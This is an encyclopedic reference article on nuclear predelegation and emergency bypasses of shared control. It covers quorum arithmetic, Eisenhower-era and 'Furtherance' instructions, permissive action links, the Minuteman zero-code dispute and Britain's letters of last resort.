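# Nuclear predelegation and emergency bypass of shared control over force

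## Why shared control over force comes with emergency exceptions

Nuclear predelegation gives military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a further order. Governments have used it because the leaders who would normally give the order might be dead or out of contact when it was needed. Armed forces and some civilian organisations that run sensitive systems have similar arrangements, which normally require several people to agree to any drastic action but require fewer in an emergency.

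The use of force ordinarily requires multi-party authorization, a rule that permits force only if several separate people or bodies agree. A veto holder is a person or body whose refusal, alone or with others, is enough to stop the use of force. In American missile silos, two keys must be turned within a short interval to launch, and they are too far apart for one person to manage both, according to *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry from The President and the Bomb. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the wider two-person rule for work on nuclear weapons, which is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

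The same Air Force instruction lets personnel break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of the weapon, though a war-plan exercise does not count as an emergency. This exception is a small emergency bypass, meaning a route that needs fewer approvals than the ordinary one and opens when someone judges that an emergency exists. The event or declaration that opens the bypass is called the trigger.

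Computing also pairs shared control with an emergency bypass. Google requires its staff to give a justification and get approval before they can access the live systems that run its services. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues) recommends a "breakglass" mechanism that bypasses the approval system completely if that system fails. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, and "break-glass provision" is another term for an emergency bypass.

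Predelegation is a bypass that covers firing the weapon itself. President Eisenhower's instructions of the 1950s, for example, allowed American forces to use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances when there was no time for a presidential decision. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 book chapter by Feaver and Geers, takes its title from those instructions. It describes predelegation as the president authorizing action in advance, without knowing exactly when or how a commander will use the permission.

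### The always/never dilemma

Arrangements for controlling nuclear weapons face a problem that Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise. Feaver (2017) explained both demands in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee. Deterrence requires "always" because an adversary that believes a clever first strike could leave an arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. The reason for "never" is that a single detonation could start an escalation that threatens civilization.

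Measures that serve one demand tend to hurt the other. Giving lower ranks the ability to fire may defeat an enemy's plan for a first strike, but it also raises the risk that someone confused in battle will use a weapon. A permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code, stops a thief but also stops a loyal crew that never receives the code. Feaver says that a system that breaks down in this way "fails impotent".

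Positive control is assurance that weapons will work when properly ordered, and negative control is assurance that nobody will use them without a proper order. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, links the two to Feaver's dilemma. A state that favours positive control builds a force that can still fire after losing contact with the centre, or "fails deadly", while a state that favours negative control builds one that does not fire. Narang treats rules requiring several people as negative controls, and an emergency bypass gives up some of that protection to recover positive control. States balance the two differently. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, found that Chinese leaders put negative control first, and found no evidence that they had given commanders advance authority.

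Feaver and Geers turn the dilemma into a trilemma by adding a third demand, that elected civilians keep far tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. Their chapter gives both sides of the argument over whether predelegation damages civilian control. The president writes the conditions, can make them as narrow as desired, and can take the power back once communications return. But in an actual emergency a military officer decides, and officers may feel pressure, which civilians would resist, to use weapons before losing them. Overall, they judge that predelegation favours "always" at the expense of both "never" and civilian control.

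### Why a quorum fails when it matters

Most nuclear exceptions are meant for decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who can order the use of force. Edelman (2026), a former US under secretary of defense, writes in *The Three-Body Problem* that decapitation is probably the only imaginable way to win a nuclear war decisively. He argues that new Russian and Chinese weapons have revived a worry that last troubled American officials some 40 years ago. The Soviet Union had the same fear in the 1980s and built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation after its leaders had died.

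Shared control is vulnerable in an attack because too few officials may be reachable to authorize force. Suppose a state's forces may fire only if at least five of seven officials agree. Cryptographers can enforce this 5-of-7 quorum with secret sharing, which splits a key into seven pieces so that any five rebuild it. If each official has a 90% chance of being reachable on an ordinary day, the chance of reaching exactly five is 12.4%, exactly six 37.2% and all seven 47.8%, so the state can assemble a quorum 97.4% of the time. Now suppose an attack cuts each official's chance of being reachable to 50%. Only 29 of the 128 equally likely combinations of reachable and unreachable officials include five or more who are reachable, so the chance of assembling a quorum falls to 22.7%.

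In general, with *n* holders who are each reachable with probability *p*, the chance of assembling at least *k* of them is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) counts the ways of choosing *i* people out of *n*. The obvious repair is to lower *k*:

| Officials who must agree, out of seven | Chance of reaching them, ordinary day (0.9 each) | Chance of reaching them, under attack (0.5 each) |
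|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.4% | 22.7% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 77.3% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 93.8% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99.2% |

The left-hand column is also the number of officials who would have to act together to misuse the force. Requiring one official instead of five raises availability by less than three percentage points on an ordinary day, but by more than 76 under attack. This makes it appealing to keep five for normal times and add a smaller number that applies only in an emergency.

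The calculation assumes that officials become unavailable independently of one another, but an attack on a capital could remove several at once. If three of the seven work in the city and die in the attack, five cannot be assembled, however safe the other four are. If all seven share a bunker that has an even chance of surviving, the chance of assembling five is 50%. The 22.7% figure therefore illustrates the problem but is not an estimate for any real system. Feaver and Geers cite a 1978 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that described a similar problem for a president acting alone. A president caught in Washington could command the forces until the attack hit, or could try to escape and survive, "but not both".

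A quorum rule also treats an official's death the same as a refusal. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three officials can block the use of force by refusing to approve it, and the deaths of any three would also block it. A good bypass would take effect only in the second case, so much depends on whether anyone can tell during an attack which has happened.

Lack of time can also prevent shared control from working, even if nobody has died. Under launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed, the time to decide may shrink to minutes, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. If a quorum has to meet in ten minutes, an official who is certain to answer within the hour may still answer too late to be counted.

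States have alternatives to emergency exceptions, but each has problems. A state can pass the leader's powers down a line of succession, but Feaver and Geers think the American line would move too slowly and doubt that more than a handful of the people on it could manage a nuclear war. A state can also let command pass to the secretary of defense and then to senior officers, but the legal basis for this is shaky, and it risks creating "multiple presidents" if contact with somebody higher up is restored and then lost again. Hardening communications against every conceivable attack would be prohibitively expensive, whereas predelegation is "essentially free".

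Leaving an exception out of the rules does not guarantee that none exists. Feaver told the Senate committee about a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions on subordinates, even to the point where they cannot do their jobs, give them more reason to invent work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. This seems the best argument for writing an exception down. A government can limit and inspect a bypass it designed, which is hard to do with one that a frustrated unit improvised.

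### What an exception costs

An exception that rescues the system in an emergency also changes how many people it takes to abuse it. The way of counting that follows is this reference's own framing, and not a result from the literature. Let *k* be the ordinary quorum. Let *j* be the number of people the bypass needs, and *c* the number of further people whom an abuser would have to win over or deceive in order to set off the trigger. The number of people who must go along, knowingly or not, before anyone can misuse the force is then:

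**the smaller of *k* and *j* + *c***

If the 5-of-7 rule has a bypass that one commander can both declare and use, *j* is one and *c* is zero, so the answer is one. The rule still nominally requires five officials to agree, but this gives no protection against misuse by whoever holds the commander's post. If the commander may act only after an officer at a separate warning centre confirms an attack, *c* rises to one and the answer is two. If the bypass needs two people and three others must certify the emergency, the answer is back to five, and the exception does not weaken the rule by this measure. So a bypass can work with very few people and still be hard to abuse, provided that other people decide when it applies.

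Feaver and Geers reach a similar conclusion about predelegation through a different argument. Predelegation exists for cases in which a commander has lost all contact with political leaders, so the commander must already hold everything needed to give a valid order. The commander therefore "must be able to make an unauthorized use look authorized" to everyone further down the chain. The formula leaves out the launch crew because, although two people may still need to turn two keys, both would be obeying what looks like a proper order.

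That may be too harsh on the crew. The formula counts only the approvals that the rules require, so it leaves out the chance that someone down the line might refuse out of conscience or suspicion. Feaver puts great weight on the people in the system, whom the testimony calls "wetware", and on the military's training to refuse illegal orders.

In other ways the count is too high. It treats each person as a separate obstacle, and often they are not. Barrett and colleagues warn that approvers in a large company tend to use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into all. They also describe an engineer who feels unable to reject a request from a manager standing over the desk. Five approvers like that may be no harder to get past than one. A false alarm is worse. If the sensors have already reported an attack that is not happening,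 the trigger is set and *c* is zero, because nobody has to win over or deceive anyone.

It also matters whether *k* and *j* describe what people are authorized to do or what they are physically able to do. Narang makes this distinction for nuclear weapons and argues that every nuclear state hands over the physical ability to use them at some point, some in peacetime and others only deep into a war. On Narang's reading of open sources, Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime but would probably send short-range missile batteries into the field early in a war with India, with few if any physical locks. The crews would still formally need an order from the top, so the number of people able to fire would change without any change to the official quorum.

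### Six questions for every case

The formula says nothing about how much damage a bypass allows or how long it stays open. Feaver and Geers ask of predelegation how far down the chain it should reach, how much latitude it should give and how the power should return to civilians. A slightly longer list serves for comparing nuclear arsenals with cryptographic keys and uncrewed weapons:

1. **What is the trigger?** A nuclear explosion on home soil is hard to mistake for anything else. Silence on a radio link can mean a dead government or a broken antenna.
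2. **Who judges that it has happened?** If the person who gains the power also makes this judgement, *c* is zero.
3. **Who receives the power?** The answer fixes *j*, and it may be a president's successor, a general or the crew of a single vehicle.
4. **How much force does it cover?** Feaver and Geers find the case for predelegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles. These have only a short time in which to be useful, and American ones would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada. Offensive weapons explode on enemy territory and add greatly to the pressure to escalate.
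5. **When does it end?** In theory authority returns to the president, or a successor, as soon as reliable contact does. Feaver and Geers expect that to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.
6. **Who reviews it?** Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team go over the past week's break-glass events at its regular meeting, and they warn that without a habit of careful auditing such events can become an everyday occurrence. A nuclear commander's decision to fire allows no such weekly correction, so any useful review has to look at the rules, the exercises and the false alarms beforehand.

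## Advance authority for American commanders to use nuclear weapons

American presidents first gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons for shooting down bombers. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence. Crews had to hit bombers far from their targets, which left little time to ask Washington, so the panel also wanted "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It expected little harm on the ground because the defensive warheads would have a combined yield of about one strategic bomb. Eisenhower signed the authorization on 18 April 1956, according to *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) from the National Security Archive, a research institute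 at George Washington University that works to get such records declassified.

This part of the arrangement soon became public. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told a news magazine that his forces could fire any weapon at a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". The Pentagon had approved the article. About a year later it withdrew permission to discuss the subject, but its message was so broad that Partridge could not tell whether it applied to his command, and he disregarded it. More precise rules followed after the *New York Times* reported the story in October 1958.

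Eisenhower's broader authorization stayed secret for much longer. On 15 May 1957, *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith and Bowie 1957) advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers. On 22 May, Eisenhower approved a general authorization that extended advance authority to cover attacks on the United States from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and nuclear attack on the continental United States. The authorization had no effect until the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and the president approved them, which took another 20 months.

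### The drafting of the instructions

When Eisenhower met senior officials on 27 June 1958, Dulles said he expected the instructions to leak and feared that allied governments would then restrict nuclear use from their territory or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read the document and that each would certify that nobody else had seen it (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He also thought that delegating authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation.

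The next draft favored commanders over allies. That September, James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, compared it with the 1957 text. He pointed out in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that one clause had originally required the consent of the country whose territory was involved. The new wording made nuclear use subject to "applicable agreements or understandings, if any", so a country that had never negotiated an agreement might have no say.

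The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records further questions from Eisenhower on 19 December 1958. He asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, said they covered any attack, "nuclear or non-nuclear", that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower wondered whether, if a submarine fired two torpedoes at an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide he had to destroy targets on land to save the rest of the fleet. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, assured him that the letter set out only principles and that each commander's own instructions would deal with such cases. Eisenhower kept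 the letter for further study.

Eisenhower approved the general instructions early in 1959, and individual versions for the commanders followed late that year. Revisions to the general instructions continued until 12 May 1960. On 2 November 1959, Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, by then deputy secretary of defense, that the language must not risk "giving license" to use the weapons. He asked Gates to brief the commanders so that they all understood the instructions the same way. Feaver and Geers add that Eisenhower told Gates he had written parts of the text himself.

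### What the instructions permitted

The instructions called the officers who held this authority "Authorizing Commanders". They included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven three- or four-star officers held the authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States if the president and his successors could not be reached.

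For the purposes of advance authority, the draft that Lay reviewed defined an attack as a major assault that posed an "immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or to major American forces, and it excluded minor incidents. The final text, as the National Security Archive (2001) quotes it, required an attack on major forces abroad to show "the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective".

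A commander could use nuclear weapons without the president's decision when "the urgency of time and circumstances" plainly ruled out waiting for it. This condition applied if the president was dead or unreachable, or if he could not be reached in time. The rule for retaliation was stricter. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reserves retaliation for the president unless immediate communication between the president and the Defense Department had become impossible. It also requires confirmation, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had occurred.

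The Atlantic commander's version is more troubling because its wording could allow silence after failed attempts to communicate to serve as evidence of a nuclear attack. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and try them all. "Only when" these attempts had established that communication was impossible could the commander "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". The lines just before the quoted passage are still secret and may have contained further conditions, but the later clause on retaliation refers back to the same procedure.

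A commander's advance authority lasted only until he could communicate with the president or a successor. Bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled in flight, and the Atlantic commander had to warn crews sent to retaliate that they might be called back before they reached their targets.

The released versions confine nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity", but the specific limits are missing. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein 2020) summarizes a February 1957 draft that gives some idea of them. The draft allowed commanders to strike only necessary military targets, with weapons no larger or more numerous than necessary, and required an immediate report to the president. At the December 1958 meeting, Quarles described a geographical limit. Commanders could pursue attacking forces into any territory except the Soviet Union, which they could enter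 only if the United States itself was under attack.

By the count in the first section, these clauses protected against abuse to quite different degrees. For retaliation, the number of people an abuser had to deceive depended on an authentication procedure that nobody outside government can inspect. For an attack on forces abroad, under the released text, the commander judged whether the attack was major, whether there was time to ask for authorization, and how to respond, so one person was enough to abuse the authority.

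### Where the wording was loose

The biggest gap, which Eisenhower had asked about, was that a general could have made the most important decision of a war, whether to use nuclear weapons first. Burr gives the example of Warsaw Pact troops overrunning American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, in which case the European commander could have started the nuclear war. This was hardly an oversight, because NATO planned at the time to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in central Europe.

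Lay's review of the August 1958 draft found smaller problems. The draft gave a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater as one example of an attack. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft belonged to the Soviet or Chinese side, and Lay asked what would happen if it came from a Middle Eastern country instead. Commanders could strike all elements of the attacking forces, including those on Soviet-bloc territory. Lay observed that, with long-range weapons, such defence might amount to retaliation. The limit on pursuit into the Soviet Union answered part of this objection, but it did not cover China, as Quarles confirmed when Eisenhower asked.

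### Authority passed further down

Eisenhower did not want the senior commanders to delegate their authority. According to the National Security Archive's reading of a less censored release of the December 1958 record, he insisted that officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe should not receive it without his specific approval. However, his 1957 authorization had provided for extending authority "where necessary and appropriate" to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower.

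Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that in practice authority to use nuclear weapons extended to much lower ranks. The November 1977 press report *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* gives his account of a major at Kunsan in South Korea who in 1960 had 12 aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg's later memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, traces the problem to Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, who Ellsberg says had passed authority to subordinates in case they lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii.

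The documents support part of this account. Ellsberg also said in 1977 that Eisenhower had delegated authority and that Kennedy and Johnson had renewed it, and papers released two decades later proved him right. But the State Department has printed only the commanders' instructions for Strategic Air Command, the Atlantic and Europe, which cannot show what Felt received or ordered. The Kunsan story is also weaker evidence of formal delegation than it first appears, because a major who believes he may launch, and whose bombs have no coded locks, is dangerous whether or not an admiral gave him permission. The testimony about sub-delegation in the Pacific seems credible, but no released order confirms it.

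Later instructions did explicitly allow a commander's authority to pass to someone else. In 1968, the versions for four commands, including the Pacific, set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass on if the commander was unavailable. These provisions follow the same logic as predelegation itself, since an attack could kill a commander as well as the president. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the provisions, though their details remain largely secret.

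### Kennedy, Johnson and "Furtherance"

Kennedy learned of the arrangements on 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration, when an aide to Eisenhower showed him the book of advance authorizations. Eleven days later McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war if the president could not be reached. Kennedy left the instructions in place because, according to Burr (2020) in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, he did not want to overturn a major military decision by the man who had commanded the D-Day landings. The instructions stayed in force through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis.

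The Cuban crisis put some strain on the air-defence authority. The rules for Florida allowed only conventional weapons, and General John Gerhart, the head of North American air defence, asked the Joint Chiefs whether this overrode his advance authority to use nuclear ones. He pointed out that most of his Nike-Hercules missile batteries had no conventional warheads. The Chiefs replied that forces around Florida were to stay non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. Superiors could therefore narrow an advance authority by order while communications worked. They also learned during the crisis that they had little conventional air defence to fall back on.

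Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara later decided that predelegation was "not in the US interest". In January 1963 he told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He nonetheless recommended updated instructions to President Johnson in March 1964, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Johnson approved the instructions, by then code-named "Furtherance", on 26 March.

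Bundy set out their contents for Johnson that September in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). The conditions became stricter as the likely damage grew:

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | What commanders could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Air or space nuclear attack on the United States | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
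| Imminent missile attack from the sea | The same | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy had a political reason for writing. Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, had talked publicly about predelegation, and Johnson had denied that any such authority existed. Bundy recommended a clarifying statement in case Eisenhower accused the president of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

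The summary also made the third row look more moderate than it was. General Andrew Goodpaster had explained in March that the instructions called for retaliation against the "Sino-Soviet" bloc, which included every Soviet and Chinese ally except Yugoslavia. China would have been hit even if it had done nothing. The general war plan of the time let a president leave China out, as the National Security Archive (2018) points out, but "Furtherance" did not give that option to commanders acting in place of a dead president.

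Johnson's advisers finally took this up on 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings about Vietnam. The White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) list three changes. A response could target either the Soviet Union or China instead of automatically targeting both, and it could be limited if the attack was small or accidental. Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The instructions would come as two documents instead of one; the second, Burr explains, summarized American nuclear agreements with other countries. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the old version, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

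Burr reads the notes as showing that even a conventional attack would previously have brought a full nuclear strike on both countries. The notes may not support that reading, because they list the full response under the first change and a nuclear response to conventional attack under the second, and don't show that the two were the same size. In Bundy's summary, the response to an assault on forces abroad excluded strikes on Soviet territory, which suggests they were different. The text that would resolve this is among the heavily censored parts of the 1964 instructions.

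### What became of the authority

Less is publicly known about predelegation after 1968. Johnson's staff passed the "Furtherance" file to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, but the available papers do not show whether President Nixon changed the policy. Feaver and Geers cite a reported 1976 plan to revoke some or all of the authority, but the National Security Archive cites studies by Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, indicating that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. Both could be true if the government revoked only part of the authority or restored it later.

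Official statements since then do not settle whether any of this advance authority survives. In 2024 the Defense Department told Congress that the president "remains the sole authority" to direct nuclear use, a policy that *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) traces to 1948. Eisenhower issued his instructions under the same policy, because on paper his commanders would have been carrying out a decision he had already made. Burr raises the possibility that plans for keeping a successor alive and in contact have replaced predelegation. When a federal appeals panel released the Eisenhower instructions in 2001, it withheld some passages, apparently because the Defense Department's representative objected that they related to war plans then in effect.

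### Did predelegation make the country safer?

Supporters of predelegation argue first that it discourages decapitation strikes, because an enemy gains much less by killing the president if commanders already hold lawful orders to retaliate. Feaver and Geers stress that these orders are lawful because they take the place of the order the president would have given, so the chain of command remains intact. But the arrangement deters only an enemy who knows or suspects that it exists, and Eisenhower meant to show his instructions to only six or seven people.

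Soviet suspicion that American commanders held advance authority may have been enough to deter an attack. Partridge had described the air-defence authority in a national magazine, and General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Soviet planners could reasonably have guessed the rest of the arrangements. But whether predelegation deterred anyone depends on what Soviet leaders believed, which cannot be learned from American instructions. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the United States could still have fired back if deterrence had failed.

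The arrangement also relied on Eisenhower's confidence that a few senior officers would stay within the instructions. One of them, General Curtis LeMay, gave him reason to worry. In 1957 LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them before they took off. The authority Eisenhower was preparing did not allow this, since it required an attack to have begun or, for a few defensive uses, to be imminent. In LeMay's defence, he was speaking before the instructions existed. The briefings that Eisenhower ordered from Gates were meant to correct such misunderstandings, but they could not remove a commander's ability to act on them.

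"Ike's Hair Trigger", the basic study of Eisenhower's decisions, published by political scientist Peter Roman in 1998, asks why civilians chose to give up some of their control over such a vital matter and "accepted increased dangers". Burr answers that Eisenhower did not believe Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction, so he thought the situations in the instructions would probably never arise. That belief explains his calm about a deliberate Soviet attack, but it explains much less about McNamara's case, in which a weapon explodes by accident and a commander who cannot reach Washington has to work out what happened.

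The instructions can also be defended as a restraint. Without them, a commander in Europe who had lost contact with Washington might have improvised and struck the Soviet Union. The rule against attacking Soviet territory unless the United States was under attack gave a local war some chance of not spreading. The National Security Archive credits the presidents with this aim but doubts that Moscow would have cooperated. The early American war plans, which called for a massive first blow, would also have made it harder to keep a war limited.

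The secrecy is harder to defend. Dulles had a real reason to keep the instructions from allies, who might have closed their bases, but the weapons might have exploded on those allies' soil. Feaver and Geers note that the government should have published presidential delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, its official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons. Admitting that the system existed need not have helped an enemy look for ways around it, though publishing every detail would have. The government did announce the air-defence weapons, and they met little public opposition.

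Secrecy also excluded people who might have found the faults. According to Burr, even top-secret studies on the vulnerability of American command systems could not freely discuss the advance authorizations. Officials exchanged papers on the problems with "Furtherance" from 1965 to 1967, but Johnson did not agree until October 1968 to drop the order to strike China regardless of who had attacked. The new instructions took effect only after a briefing for the commanders on 4 November.

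## Code locks on American weapons and sealed letters on British submarines

Eisenhower's 1959 instructions set limits on his commanders, but hardly any American weapons then had a lock that could stop an officer from exceeding them. The United States later added coded locks so that people without authority to fire the weapons would be unable to. Britain instead gives its submarines everything they need to fire, along with a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed.

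### Why the United States began locking its weapons

In December 1960, fifteen members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied soldiers guarding, moving and handling American nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who went with them, saw German pilots sitting in aircraft that carried American bombs. Only one American sentry with a rifle was there to stop them from taking off. The journalist Eric Schlosser describes the visit in *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (2014), a magazine article reposted by Common Dreams.

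Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. According to the National Security Archive, American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic person might try to fire one. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for all weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces would fire.

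Some early PALs used a four-digit code that could be split between two people, so neither could unlock the weapon alone. Schlosser says a skilled technician could have defeated these locks within a few hours, so they were mainly useful for buying time. Later models have longer codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims for the locks in a memo of 29 May, from the easiest to the hardest:

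1. stopping a single deranged person
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner expected the available equipment to work well against a lone individual and to deter troops. The fourth aim needed more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if anyone tried to get around the lock. He also had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that troops might carry close to the front, where an enemy could most easily capture it.

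The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for code locks. They worried that locks would make weapons less reliable, and argued that the result could be disastrous if a code failed to arrive in an emergency. The Air Force and Navy kept locks off the weapons in their sole custody for years. One Air Force general warned that knowledgeable saboteurs could use the locks to "dud" the entire force of Minuteman missiles, which are kept in underground silos in the United States.

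The services preferred to rely on discipline. They introduced the two-person rule and a programme to screen out people with psychological or drug problems. But the rule does not stop two people who agree to use a weapon without authorisation. Schlosser writes that in early 1964 nothing could have prevented an American bomber or missile crew from attacking the Soviet Union.

American missile submarines went the longest without needing a code from outside to launch. The Navy had better reasons than the Air Force for doing without one, since nobody was likely to capture a submarine at sea, no foreign troops had custody of its missiles, and radio messages do not easily reach a submerged boat. But in 1992 an official commission on nuclear safety recommended a device that would prevent the crew from launching without a message from outside, and the Navy had it fully in place by October 1997.

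### The Minuteman zero-code dispute

The Minuteman force had a coded switch that kept a missile from accepting a launch command. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and that all the crews knew it. After press reports repeated this, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

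Blair (2015) answered with Air Force manuals. A June 1973 manual gives 00000000 as the setting of the code switches "under normal conditions". The 1978 manual also gives a normal setting, but crews had to replace it with a real code before launching, so the 1973 setting alone does not prove the point. The launch checklists are better evidence. In the 1973 checklist, a crew member turned a switch to enable the missiles, and no step called for entering a code. The 1978 checklist added that step.

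Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 also supports Blair. It describes a project to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. The passage Blair quotes does not give the digits, so the evidence for the zeros comes from the manuals and the memories of former crew members. But the history does establish that the crews already had the code, which matters more because a secret number kept in the same room would have been no better than eight zeros.

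The Air Force made the change partly to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, and planned to let one officer sleep during a shift. Blair says that crews had always slept on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had ignored it. Once the Air Force officially allowed this, it needed a physical safeguard to replace the second officer's watch, so it moved the code out of the launch centre and into the launch order.

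Senior officials seem not to have known how weak the earlier arrangement was. In an older article, copied in io-port's *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), Blair recalls McNamara saying confidently that he had personally had locks installed on Minuteman missiles. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching the missiles, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

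### Who holds the codes

The Minuteman case is an extreme example of a problem with every lock. Wiesner told Kennedy that a PAL code "could be held at any echelon of command" and could be released to the American custodian in the field in an emergency. Control and readiness would then return to what they were before the lock was installed.

Suppose 100 sites each have one weapon, and headquarters keeps the codes. In peacetime, a rogue team at one site cannot use its weapon without help from someone at headquarters. If headquarters sends out all the codes during a crisis, each team can fire on its own, so control depends on the teams' obedience even though the locks are still in place.

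Releasing the codes early therefore has much the same effect as predelegation, except that a code gives a commander the ability to fire rather than permission. Predelegation protects against decapitation only if the commander has both. A government can also release the codes as a precaution without giving permission, which leaves its officers able to fire without authority.

The code is also harder to take back than authority. A president can cancel a commander's authority with one message if communications work, but people who have read the code still know it, so someone has to reset the lock, possibly at every weapon. A crisis is a bad time to do that, and a commander may hesitate to make the force less ready while the danger lasts.

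### The prime minister's letters

In Britain only the prime minister can authorize a nuclear launch, and all the country's nuclear weapons are on four submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* how a launch order would normally travel. Two operators handle the message at every stage, and two officers on the submarine, neither of them the captain, check that it is genuine.

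The letters of last resort are for when no such message can come. They are the last of several fallbacks described in declassified papers from the 1980s. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a post on the British defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, quotes these papers at length. As tension rose, the prime minister would appoint two ministers as nuclear deputies, one in Whitehall and the other at the fleet headquarters in Northwood, just outside London. Groups of ministers and officials could also disperse around the country, and if both deputies died, the senior surviving minister would take control of the submarines.

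The same papers show that Britain used predelegation where its weapons were vulnerable. If nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command could not reach any political authority, he could order retaliation himself. He had this power because his bombers had to take off to survive and would soon run out of fuel. The naval commander had no equivalent authority because his submarines could stay hidden and wait.

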